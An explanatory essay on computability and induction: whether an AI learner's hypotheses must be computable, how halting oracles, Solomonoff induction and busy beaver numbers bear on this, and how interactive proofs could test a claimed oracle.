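# Whether a bounded AI needs computable hypotheses: Turing completeness, oracles and the limits of what a learner can represent

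## What does it mean for a learner's hypotheses to be computable?

In the theory of induction, a learner is any procedure that turns past observations into predictions or verdicts on hypotheses. A hypothesis is computable, roughly, if some computer program can work out its predictions. A learner that runs on an ordinary computer is itself a program, and Solomonoff induction, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal learner, uses programs as its hypotheses. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have known of well-defined problems that no program can solve in every case. If the world contained a source of correct answers to such a problem, a learner whose hypotheses were all programs would have no fully correct description of that world. Whether this would put the learner at a disadvantage, and whether the learner could find out, is disputed.

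A short version of the dispute took place in November 2012 in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Causal Universes* (2012), a post on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the forum, had written about Time-Turners, devices in the Harry Potter novels that send a wizard back in time without letting him change anything that has already happened. In such a world, events at eight o'clock depend on events at nine and vice versa, so no simulation can compute them in order, but a program can still find the histories that obey the rules. His example was a four-by-four grid of Conway's Game of Life, in which fixed rules make cells live or die at each tick, with one cell taking its state from the future. Three ticks of this grid take 48 bits to write down, and a computer can go through all 2^48 candidate histories (about 281 trillion) and discard those that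 break the rules. A world can therefore be computable without any normal order of cause and effect. A learner that gives some kind of world probability zero can never come to believe in it, whatever it observes. Yudkowsky ended by asking how to list every world that a superintelligent AI should be able to come to believe in, including worlds with hypercomputers, machines that compute what no ordinary computer can.

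One commenter, taking the view of someone about to write the AI, argued that the program would run on an ordinary computer, so only a computable model could count as its hypothesis about the world. Even if the world were non-computable, a non-computable model would be useless to the AI, and a computable approximation was the best it could have. Another commenter suggested a world that contains Turing oracles, boxes that answer questions no program can answer, and proposed giving the AI one. The first commenter replied that the AI could not tell such a box from a finite one whose limit lay beyond anything the AI could ask about. When asked about an AI that lived where infinitely many computations fit into a finite time, and so could check the box's answers, the first commenter said it would also need to exchange infinitely many messages with the box. In support, the first commenter quoted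 a paragraph from another LessWrong post, which said that if our universe is Turing computable, people may talk about whole hierarchies of halting oracles, but they cannot predict an oracle's output well enough to tell it by experiment from merely computable reasoning.

The two then realized that one of them had been asking which hypotheses an AI should consider, while the other had been asking which ones anyone can now program it to consider. The programmer accepted this and granted that some imaginable reasoner might conceive of uncomputable things as well.

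That settled the misunderstanding, but not the programmer's two claims. Uselessness and indistinguishability need separate tests, because a hypothesis might be impossible to tell from its rivals and still be the most convenient one to reason with. Both claims also depend on the meaning of "computable", which has several exact definitions.

### Turing machines, sequences and measures

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines the head's next move. Nobody has found a systematic procedure that such a machine cannot carry out, and according to the Church–Turing thesis there is none. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can produce the same output as any other Turing machine when given its description and input. A system is Turing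 complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough memory and time. Common programming languages are Turing complete, but a laptop is Turing complete only if we ignore its memory limit.

An infinite sequence is computable if some program outputs its nth symbol for every n. The digits of pi are computable, but most infinite sequences are not. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so one can number all the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but no such numbering can include every infinite sequence. An article in Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, applies this counting argument to mathematical problems in general.

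A hypothesis can assign probabilities to sequences instead of singling one out, in which case it is a measure. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines a measure as a function ρ that gives every finite string x a probability ρ(x), where the empty string has probability 1 and the probability of x equals the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol continuations. The probability of the symbol a after the string x is then ρ(xa)/ρ(x). A measure is computable if a program can approximate ρ(x) to any stated accuracy. If the probabilities of the continuations can add up to less than ρ(x), the function is a semimeasure, and one can read the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends after x.

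A weaker requirement is that a quantity be limit computable, meaning that some program outputs an endless sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right value. The program does not indicate when the guesses have settled, so a user can have the correct value without knowing it.

### The halting problem and oracles

The halting problem is the standard example of a task that no program can do. The task is to decide, given a program and its input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose a program H did this correctly in every case. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever; if H outputs no, D stops. Now suppose D is given its own text. If H outputs yes, meaning that D stops, then D loops forever. If H outputs no, then D stops. H is wrong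 in both cases, so no such program can exist.

This proof rules out a single program that answers every case correctly, but not a separate program for each case. For any one program and input, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, though perhaps nobody knows which. The complete list of answers is even limit computable. An algorithm can start by guessing "never halts" for every program, run them all side by side, and change its guess for each program that stops. Each guess changes at most once and ends up right. But someone who sees a program still running after a billion steps cannot in general tell whether the current guess is final.

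The article in Strange Horizons uses the busy beaver numbers to describe how long one would have to wait before concluding that a machine will never stop. BB(N) is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with N instructions that eventually stops. Anyone who knew BB(N) could run each machine of that size for more than BB(N) steps and conclude that any still running would never stop. Since this would solve the halting problem, no program can compute BB(N) from N, and the numbers grow faster than any computable function. But each BB(N) is finite, so a finite box that ran each program for more than BB(N) steps would answer correctly for every machine with N instructions, which strengthens the programmer's 2012 comparison.

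In 1939 Turing considered what a machine could do if it were given answers that it could not compute. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with one additional operation, which lets it write down a question and get the correct answer in a single step. The theory does not specify how the oracle gets the answer. With a halting oracle, the machine can decide whether any ordinary program halts. It cannot decide this for all programs that call the oracle, because the argument about H and D applies to them too. A stronger oracle can decide it for those programs, but not for all programs that call the stronger oracle. Repeating this step produces the hierarchy mentioned in the paragraph quoted in 2012.

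The forum post *An additional problem with Solomonoff induction* also uses a universal Turing machine with a halting oracle as an example of a hypercomputer, and considers a prior (a learner's initial probabilities) over the programs of such a machine. We can define this prior without having a halting oracle, but computing with it requires one, or something equally strong.

It also matters whether the oracle is part of the AI or outside it. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* states the halting limit for a closed computable system, and a computer connected to a halting oracle is not closed. Such a computer can correctly answer halting questions by passing on what the oracle tells it, and it can use those answers in further calculations. If the connection is cut, it has only the answers it stored. The programmer held that an oracle outside the AI would not widen the AI's own hypotheses,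 and that the superhuman part would have to belong to the AI itself to do so. The other commenter proposed an oracle supplied by the environment, so the two were describing different systems.

### The world, the hypothesis and the procedure

In the exchange, "computable" referred sometimes to the universe, sometimes to the AI's model of the universe, and sometimes to the AI itself. One of these can be computable when another is not, as the example of a coin shows.

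If a fair coin is tossed forever, with 1 written for heads and 0 for tails, the chance that the first n tosses match a given sequence is 2^(−n). This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so every particular infinite sequence has probability zero. There are no more computable sequences than programs, and programs can be numbered, so the computable sequences can be put in a numbered list. Each has probability zero, and the probabilities in such a list add up to zero, so with probability one the coin produces a sequence that no program outputs.

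The hypothesis that a coin is fair is very easy to compute. It gives every string of n symbols the probability 2^(−n), which a one-line program can calculate. The learner's procedure is equally simple, since it gives heads a probability of one half before every toss. We can score the procedure by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what it then observed, measured in bits. Here the loss is one bit per toss. If the coin is fair, no other procedure has a lower expected loss, whatever its computing power, unless it has information about the tosses themselves.

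A fair objection is that this argument is too easy, because the law behind the tosses is computable and only the outcomes are not. So when someone calls the world uncomputable, we should ask whether they mean its laws or its data.

The halting sequence is a harder case. Its nth symbol is 1 if the nth program in some fixed numbering halts, and 0 if it does not. No program outputs this sequence either, but it has a short, exact description. Almost every infinite sequence of coin tosses has no such description in any fixed formal language, because there are far more sequences than descriptions. *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* (2007), a blog post, includes cases like the halting sequence by treating computable models as part of a wider class of definable models. An ordinary computer can store the definition of the halting sequence as easily as any other sentence. Whether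 such a hypothesis is useless depends on how much the stored definition could help a learner that cannot work out the symbols.

The learner's procedure can also be uncomputable when the world and the learner's answer are both computable. Sunehag and Hutter describe an agent that sees a binary sequence one bit at a time, and they assume that a hidden program generates the sequence. Under their principle of computability, anyone who predicts how a sequence continues should name a program that produces the predicted bits. The agent still needs a rule for choosing among programs. Suppose the rule is to pick the shortest program whose output matches the bits seen so far. (The length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a finite string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity.) To apply this rule, the agent must know that every shorter program will fail. Some of those programs will have printed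 nothing yet, and no general method can determine whether they ever will.

Their principle is close to the programmer's position, but it is based on a requirement for the agent's output, not on a claim about which worlds are possible. They separately assume that a program generates the data.

### Why a finite record is always computable

A learner observes only finitely many symbols of an uncomputable sequence. As Sunehag and Hutter mention in passing, some program prints any given finite string, if only because a program can contain the string. No finite body of data therefore contradicts every computable hypothesis. For example, a million correct answers from a halting oracle form a computable sequence, and so do the results of a million coin tosses.

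Only an infinite family of questions can be uncomputable, because the answer to any single question with a finite answer can be written into a program. The 2007 blog post's example of something definable but not computable is the set of numbers that programs of less than 100 kilobytes can print. The post explains that one might try to find them by running all the programs and writing down the results, but many would loop for ever. This shows that the obvious method never finishes, but it doesn't show that the set is uncomputable. There are only finitely many programs below 100 kilobytes, so if each prints at most one number, the set is finite and some program contains the complete list. However, no program can produce the right list for every size limit.

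The remaining disagreement is mainly about cases the learner has not yet seen. A program that stores a million halting answers reproduces them without error but has no basis for answering the next question. The hypothesis "this box is a halting oracle", by contrast, fixes an answer to every further question, even if the learner cannot work out that answer.

Description length also matters. The simplest way to store a million answers takes about a million bits, while a sentence or two defines the halting sequence, so a learner that prefers short hypotheses has a reason to care about the difference even with limited data. A short program may also be too slow to be useful. "Run each program for 10^100 steps and report which have stopped" is a short, computable instruction, but no computer anyone could build would finish it.

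### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, covers the first two of these matters but not running time. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces its two main ideas to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham, who advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff's learner keeps every program that agrees with the observations and gives shorter ones more weight.

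The definition starts from a universal Turing machine U that reads its program from a one-way input tape and writes on a one-way output tape, so that it cannot take back what it has written. The Solomonoff probability of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where l(p) is the length of the program p in bits and the sum runs over the programs that make U output x, with or without further symbols after it. To avoid counting anything twice, a program enters the sum only if no shorter initial part of it already makes U output x. One can think of M(x) as the chance that U's output begins with x when coin tosses fill its input tape. A program that is ten bits shorter than another has 2^10, or 1,024, times its weight. To predict, the learner gives the next symbol a the probability M(xa)/M(x), which amounts to striking out the programs that have disagreed with the record and adding up the weights of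 the others. Some programs print a few symbols and then nothing more, so M is a semimeasure and falls short of being a measure.

This scheme can represent chance without special treatment. For example, a machine T that copies its input tape to its output tape represents a fair coin, because the only program that counts towards a string x of n symbols is x itself, with weight 2^(−n). More generally, according to Sunehag and Hutter, the functions that Turing machines define this way are the lower semicomputable semimeasures, those whose values some program can approximate from below. They include every computable measure.

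Most of what makes the theory attractive follows from one inequality, which goes by the name of dominance. Write M_T for the semimeasure that a machine T defines. Then for every string x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−l(q)) · M_T(x),

where q is the prefix that makes U imitate T. The proof takes a line: whenever the program p makes T output x, the program qp makes U output x, and its weight is 2^(−l(q)) times the weight of p. Take logarithms, and the inequality becomes a limit on loss. Over a record of any length, the total log loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds that of T by at most l(q) bits. If the prefix for the coin machine were 50 bits long, then after a million tosses Solomonoff induction would have lost at most 1,000,050 bits, against the coin hypothesis's 1,000,000.

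Dominance holds for each string separately, and the proof does not require that a program generated the string. The forum post *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable* relies on this to argue that Solomonoff induction will predict as well as we do, whether or not the universe is computable, so long as our own methods of reasoning are computable. Solomonoff induction can reproduce the uncomputable parts of the environment only after seeing them, but we have no systematic way to predict those parts in advance either. The inequality supports this argument for predictions, although the constant l(q) could be very large if T has to imitate a human reasoner. The inequality does not cover uses of a hypothesis other than deriving probabilities from it.

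Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which of the programs that have so far printed only part of x will go on to print the rest, which is a form of the halting problem. A program can approach M(x) from below by running all candidates for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The prediction M(xa)/M(x) is a ratio of two such quantities, so successive estimates of it can rise or fall before they settle, and it is only limit computable.

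So a learner can have a program for every hypothesis and still use a procedure that no program can carry out. Some of the hypotheses are also not computable in the strict sense. M is one of the lower semicomputable semimeasures that the mixture covers, because U is a Turing machine, but no program can approximate all of M's values to a stated accuracy. The programmer of 2012 therefore could not have written an exact Solomonoff inductor.

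## Can any test tell a true halting oracle from a large finite one?

The programmer in the 2012 exchange held that an AI could never tell a halting oracle from a finite box whose limit lay beyond any question the AI could ask. The logician Martin Davis had raised a related problem in 1958. He asked how we could rule out that extraterrestrial visitors might one day give us a device that computes an uncomputable function. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) quotes Davis and treats the device as a black box. Testers can type in questions, read the answers and time them, but they cannot look inside.

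Wei Dai (2005), in the mailing-list post *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens offering to sell Earth boxes that answer one halting question an hour. Scientists test a free sample and find no mistakes. In reply, Moshe Looks guessed that the box solved the halting problem only for programs up to some size S, perhaps as large as the number of atoms in the universe. The scientists' results would be consistent with this guess.

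### The order of the quantifiers

Call a device finite if it always gives an answer and some program could reproduce its answers. Two statements are then true:

- For every finite list of halting questions, there is a finite device that answers all of them correctly.
- For every finite device, there is a halting question that it answers wrongly.

A table of answers proves the claim about lists. A century of testing at one question an hour produces 876,600 answers, which fit into about 110 kilobytes. The claim about devices follows from the argument about H and D, with H replaced by a program F that reproduces the device's answers. The device is wrong about whether the resulting program D halts. Since D is F plus a few extra lines, this question is only slightly longer than the device's own program.

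The statements are compatible because the device in the first may depend on the list, and the question in the second may depend on the device. Reversing the order of the quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") makes both false. If one finite device answered every list correctly, the halting problem would be computable. No finite list can expose every finite device, because a finite device could store the answers to that list in a table.

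Whether a finite box can match a true oracle on every question the learner can ask depends on which is fixed first, the box or the limit on the learner's questions. The programmer of 2012 fixed what the AI could ask and then chose a box with a higher limit. The programmer is right in that case, because for every length L, some finite device gives the same answers as a true oracle to all questions of at most L symbols. But if the box is fixed first and the learner's memory keeps growing, the learner will eventually be able to write down a question that the box answers wrongly, although it may not recognize the answer as wrong.

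A finite set of tests can therefore refute the claim that a box is a halting oracle but cannot establish it, as Leitsch and colleagues conclude. *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* reduces the difficulty to the general problem of induction, and indeed no finite set of observations proves a universal law. An untested pocket calculator in a sealed case raises the same doubt, but we can open the calculator, read its program and prove that it adds correctly for all inputs. To do the same for a halting oracle, we would need a physical theory of how the box works. *Hypercomputation* similarly requires a scientific justification for trusting the resource, because testers can check its answers only in the simpler cases that they can calculate themselves.

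### Step-bounded and size-bounded oracles

"A large finite oracle" can mean two devices that respond very differently to testing. A step-bounded oracle runs each program for a fixed number of steps, B, and reports "never halts" if the program has not stopped by then. Suppose B is 10^100 and testers give the oracle a one-line program that counts from 1 to 10^101 and stops. The oracle reports "never halts", but the testers can easily prove that the program halts, so they know the answer is wrong without running the program.

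A tester who doesn't know the device's bound B can ask about programs that count to 10^10, then to 10^(10^10), and so on. Each program is only a few symbols longer than the one before, but the bound a device needs to answer correctly soon exceeds what any machine in the physical universe could run.

Another test doesn't require a proof that any particular program halts. The testers choose a program p for which the device reports "halts", then write a second program that counts to N before running p. The second program halts if and only if p does, so a true oracle gives the same answer for both, whatever N is. An oracle bounded at B steps changes its answer to "never halts" once N exceeds B, so at least one of its two answers must be wrong. The testers can find a bound of 10^100 in a few hundred questions by repeatedly halving the interval between a delay that passes and one that fails.

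The makers of a fake could respond by adding a routine that recognizes idle counting, or a program that searches a formal system of mathematics for proofs of halting, up to some maximum length. The testers could then ask about a program P that searches all proofs up to that length for a proof that P itself halts. P loops forever if it finds one and stops if it does not. If the formal system proves only true statements, P finds no such proof and stops. The testers can follow this reasoning and conclude that P halts, but a device that relies on those proofs cannot establish this. To write P, however, the testers must guess the formal system and the maximum length, and the makers may have used a stronger system or a higher limit.

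A size-bounded oracle, the device that the programmer of 2012 needed, answers correctly for every program up to S bits, however long the program runs. None of these tests detects it if every program used is at most S bits long. Adding a delay lengthens a program by only a few symbols, so the answers remain consistent. The program D still exposes the oracle in principle, but D must be longer than S bits, because the oracle is wrong about D and right about every program up to that length. A learner that can never write a program longer than S bits gets exactly the answers that a true oracle would give.

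A finite oracle that stored its answers in a plain table would need about 2 × 10^301 entries to cover all programs of up to 1,000 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A more compact design is an oracle that reports whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps, where that number is at least the busy beaver number for programs of up to S bits.

### A worked example with Busy Beaver numbers

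The mathematician Tibor Radó, who introduced the Busy Beaver numbers in 1962, sorted Turing machines by their number of states, the internal settings a machine can be in. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states and two tape symbols takes when it starts on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870.

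There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but many differ only in ways that do not affect the result, so the collaborators had to examine only 181,385,789. The halting machines were easy to identify, because a computer can run 47 million steps in a fraction of a second. For the others, the collaborators wrote algorithms that prove whole families of machines never halt. Most of these algorithms look for a set of configurations (the machine's state and tape contents) that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

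Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the whole argument. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference in the field, has accepted the paper, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026). According to BusyBeaverWiki, contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, a second proof checker, in July 2026, using the AI model Claude for most of the work.

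A box could run each machine for 47,176,870 steps and report "never halts" if the machine has not stopped by then. At a billion steps a second, it would answer each question in less than a twentieth of a second. If the testers may ask only about five-state machines, they can go through all 16.7 trillion without finding an error, so no test limited to those questions can distinguish this finite box from a halting oracle.

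The same box fails on some six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists a record machine from January 1990 that halts after 13,122,572,797 steps. The box reports "never halts", but a tester whose computer runs a billion steps a second can watch the machine halt after about 13 seconds. Raising the bound to 10^100 would fix this case, but the box would still be wrong about a machine from August 2000 that halts after more than 6 × 10^119 steps. Nobody has run that machine one step at a time. Its discoverers used simulators that prove general rules about a machine's behavior and then skip enormous numbers of steps.

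Writing down the later records takes towers of exponents, where 10↑↑3 means 10^(10^10), a tower of three tens. The record from 2022 is a tower of more than 15 tens. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that an anonymous contributor called mxdys broke it in June 2025 and then broke the new record nine days later. The current record machine runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, a tower of tens whose height is a tower of tens whose own height is a tower of eight tens. Its full rule table has twelve entries. A tester who asks whether this machine halts already has a proof that it does, but no device that has to run the steps could answer correctly.

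A finite bound of S(6) would still be high enough for every six-state machine, but nobody knows its value. On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list had 1,303 undecided six-state machines, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. One undecided machine is Antihydra. Whether it halts depends on a problem like the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about repeatedly applying a simple arithmetical rule. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never halts, but nobody has a proof. If a box answered "never halts" for Antihydra, the testers couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

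With more states, the questions include famous open problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard system of axioms for mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove that it never halts from those axioms alone. A true oracle would correctly answer whether the machine halts, but testers relying only on those axioms could not confirm the answer.

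### Why waiting exposes only one kind of error

If a box reports "never halts" for a program that does halt, anyone who runs the program for long enough will see the error. Waiting can't expose the opposite error, a report of "halts" for a program that runs forever, because the program might always stop at the next step. Requiring the box to give the number of steps as well would help, since testers could run the program for that long and check. A step-bounded oracle reports "halts" only after the program has stopped, so it makes only the first kind of error, though the wait to expose it may be longer than the life of the universe.

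To expose a false "halts", the testers need a proof that the program never stops. This is easy for many programs, such as those that return to an earlier configuration and so must repeat themselves. But Leitsch and colleagues prove that no computable limit on proof length works for an undecidable problem. If a computable function g gave a limit g(n) on the length of the shortest proof of every provable statement of length n, a program could check the finitely many proofs up to that length and determine whether the statement is provable. That would decide the undecidable problem, so g cannot exist. Asking the box to supply proofs is therefore not a complete solution. Some proofs would be too long to read, and some true statements of the form "this program never halts" have no proof in the chosen system.

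Leitsch and colleagues propose testing the box on programs for which people already have proofs. If it got them all right and took no longer when the proofs were long, this would suggest that it was not searching for proofs. I think this would be very weak evidence, partly because a stored table would also answer every question equally fast.

The halting questions that a fixed device fails are not rare. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) show in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* that, for each algorithm, the share of programs of at most n bits for which it gives a wrong answer or none stays above some positive level once n is large enough. This is true even if the algorithm can toss coins. The result holds for the efficient programming languages that define Kolmogorov complexity but not for every way of writing programs. For example, an algorithm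 can be right about almost all Turing machines whose tape is infinite in only one direction, because most of them soon run off the end.

If a device were wrong about 1% of long programs, it would have a better than 99.99% chance of giving at least one wrong answer to 1,000 random questions about them. Random questions also keep the makers from preparing a table of answers to just the questions on the test. But the testers would still have to recognize the wrong answer, and a size-bounded oracle is wrong only about programs above its size limit.

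### Finney's objection

The tests so far use questions whose answers people can check. In a reply to Dai, *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, the cryptographer Hal Finney (2005) argued that a fast but ordinary algorithm could pass all such tests. If the testers ask about a problem they have already solved, a correct answer might show only that the box has more computing power than humanity. If they ask about an unsolved problem and can check the answer efficiently, the problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard to solve. If P = NP, meaning that an efficient algorithm exists for all of them, the aliens might have put that algorithm in the box. Finney found this much easier to believe than a true halting oracle.

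Dai thought it very unlikely that P = NP, and suggested using the box to search for a proof either way. In case P did equal NP, he proposed tests with planted solutions, in which the testers pick a random solution and then construct a hard problem that has it. Finney answered that it might be impossible to prove or disprove P = NP from the usual axioms, and that problems constructed around a known solution might be easier than problems of the same kind in general.

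Planted solutions rule out a table prepared in advance, because the testers create the problems after the box arrives. But solving such a problem takes only a finite search, so a fast enough computer would pass whether or not P = NP. Bruno Marchal, another member of the list, concluded that testing the box would only measure how advanced the aliens' mathematics was. Finney added that a box able to solve every problem people gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

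### A tester with infinite computing power

An AI with infinite computing power, like the one the other commenter imagined in 2012, could check the box's answers one by one. Suppose its computer takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for the next, and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps in one second. The AI can run any program on this computer and have a light switch on if the program halts. If the light is still off after one second, the program never halts, so the AI can check both "halts" and "never halts" answers.

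The programmer objected that the AI would also need infinite communication with the box, through either infinitely many questions or one of infinite length. This is correct, because after any finite number of questions, however thoroughly the AI has checked the answers, some finite device would have given the same ones. The programmer granted that a universe with infinite computation would probably allow infinite communication too, but pointed out that this isn't logically necessary.

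The objection matters less than it seems to, because this AI can now answer halting questions about ordinary programs without the box. But the programmer also applied the argument to the AI's own equipment, saying that from the inside, an infinitely fast component might be impossible to distinguish from a very good finite imitation. The AI would need some reason to trust its computer other than a list of correct results.

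### How a weak tester can question a stronger machine

A tester who can ask randomly chosen follow-up questions can efficiently check much more than one who only receives a single written solution. Finney's assumption that an efficiently checkable answer must come from a problem in NP holds only for the second kind of tester.

Leitsch and colleagues use graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, to show how a tester can check a box's answer without solving the problem. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the box answers that two graphs are not isomorphic. The tester secretly picks one by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels, and asks the box which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough box can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so the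 box can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

The sum-check protocol uses the same idea to check a very long addition. As a small example, suppose that the question is how many ways there are to make "x or y" true, where x and y can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The polynomial

g(x, y) = x + y − xy

equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so the answer is the sum of g over the four combinations, which is 3. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

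The box reports a total of 3 and sends the polynomial obtained by summing over y alone, g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 1. The tester checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the reported total, and 1 + 2 = 3. The tester then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for x, which gives 6. The box must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6. It sends g(5, y) = 5 − 4y, and the tester checks that the values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up correctly, 5 + 1 = 6. Finally, the tester picks a random y, say 7, and compares 5 − 4 × 7 = −23 with g(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23. The two values match, so the tester accepts.

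Suppose instead that the box reports a total of 4. The true polynomial x + 1 would fail the tester's addition, so the box must send a different one, such as 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The lines 2x + 1 and x + 1 cross only at x = 0. At the random point 5, the false line gives 11 instead of 6, so the box must justify another wrong value. It might send 5 + y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. At y = 7 this gives 12, but the tester calculates that g(5, 7) is −23, which is 78 modulo 101, and rejects the answer. A wrong total is accepted only if one of the random numbers falls where a false line crosses the true one, which has a probability of at most 2/101.

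With two variables, the tester could add the four terms directly. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 terms, but the protocol needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of g. The polynomials may have a higher degree, but replacing 101 with a larger prime keeps the probability of error small.

An extension of this method leads to the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which an efficient tester can check a powerful machine's answers in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited by a fixed power of the problem's length, however long it takes. One such problem is whether a program halts if it may use only 1,000 squares of tape. The tester can check either answer, "halts" or "never halts". But the problem is computable, because a machine with limited memory has finitely many configurations and must eventually stop or repeat one.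 Passing the test therefore shows that a box has great computing power, but not that it can solve an uncomputable problem. The theorem also means that an efficient tester who questions a single box in this way cannot check its answers to the general halting problem, which is outside PSPACE.

### Checking halting answers with two devices

Two boxes that cannot communicate allow a stronger test, because the tester can check their answers against each other. The tester sends each box a random question and accepts or rejects the pair of answers according to a fixed rule. The boxes may share quantum entanglement, which can correlate their answers more strongly than any plan agreed in advance could, but does not let them exchange messages.

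In 2020 Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved that a test of this kind can check the answer "halts" for any program. Their theorem is MIP* = RE, where RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a Turing machine can confirm in finite time. Lin (2025) explains in *MIP^co = coRE* that one can turn any program into a game for the two boxes. Their best possible chance of winning is 1 if the program halts and below one half if it never halts. The tester can repeat the game, and if the program never halts, the boxes have less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning 20 games in a row.

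The tester's work depends on the program's length, not its running time. A compression procedure makes this possible by turning a game into one that takes the tester far less work, while preserving the difference between a winning chance of 1 and a chance below one half. Roughly, the tester runs the program for n steps and accepts if it has stopped. If it hasn't, the tester plays a compressed version of the same game with a much larger n. The boxes do the remaining work, and in the original construction the entanglement they need grows with the program's running time. No physically possible pair of boxes could supply enough entanglement for the record six-state machine.

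The answer "never halts" requires a different theorem. MIP^co is the corresponding class when the boxes may share a more general kind of entanglement, in which both measure a single system and the order of their measurements makes no difference. Its "no" cases are the easy ones to confirm, because an algorithm can calculate a series of falling upper limits on the chance of winning. If the true chance is below one half, one of these limits eventually proves it. This places MIP^co inside coRE, the class of problems whose "no" answers a Turing machine can confirm in finite time. *On the complexity of zero gap MIP* (2020) treated the equality of the two classes as an open question.

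Lin claims to have proved that they are, in a preprint dated 9 October 2025. The proof adapts the compression procedure to the more general kind of entanglement and runs to more than 150 pages, so it is safer to treat the result as a claim than an established theorem. If the proof is correct, every program has a game that the boxes can win with certainty if the program never halts, but with a probability below one half if it halts. A tester could then check that a program never halts without waiting and without a written proof, provided that boxes with this kind of entanglement can exist.

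Each series of wins in any of these games supports one answer about one program. When the answer is "halts", two finite devices with enough computing power and entanglement could also win, by running the program until it stopped. For every program that never halts, Lin also constructs a game in which the more general kind of entanglement raises the chance of winning by a fixed margin over the ordinary kind. If the boxes kept winning at the higher rate, that would be strong statistical evidence that they had something no pair of separated finite quantum devices can have. But they might still handle only programs up to a certain length, and the tester would find that limit only by asking about a longer program.

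## Can a computer refute a theory whose predictions it cannot compute?

Kelly and Schulte (1995) prove in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* that a computer can test some theories whose predictions it can't compute. This would be impossible on a common view of testing, in which a scientist works out what a theory predicts, compares each prediction with the data, and rejects the theory at the first mismatch. The paper also gives an argument for this view. If the view were always right, it would support the programmer's claim in 2012 that an uncomputable model is useless to an AI.

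A program that tests a theory with uncomputable predictions will lack the correct prediction for some observation. If it has no prediction, it has to guess whether the data agree with the theory, and some possible data will make the guess wrong. If it has a wrong prediction, it will reject the theory when the data match the correct prediction and keep it when they match the wrong one. There must be infinitely many such observations, because a programmer could put the correct predictions for finitely many observations in a table, which would make the theory's predictions computable.

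The argument leaves out the fact that a tester can use later data to judge earlier data. Whether this helps depends on how many different observations are possible at each moment.

### Verdicts with certainty and verdicts in the limit

Kelly and Schulte represent everything a learner will ever observe as a data stream, an infinite sequence of observations, each coded as a number. A hypothesis is the set of streams on which it is true. A complete hypothesis fixes every observation, so it is true on exactly one stream. An incomplete hypothesis, such as "every even-numbered observation is 1", leaves some observations unspecified and is true on many streams. Hypotheses in this scheme do not assign probabilities, so the scheme does not cover the hypothesis that a coin is fair.

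A test method reads the stream one observation at a time. After each observation it outputs 1 for "true", 0 for "false" or a question mark. It refutes a hypothesis with certainty if its first output other than a question mark is a 0 on exactly the streams where the hypothesis is false. It verifies the hypothesis with certainty if that output is a 1 on exactly the streams where the hypothesis is true. A method that does both decides the hypothesis with certainty. The method has to succeed on every stream because a method that ignored the data and always output 0 would be right about any single stream on which the hypothesis is false.

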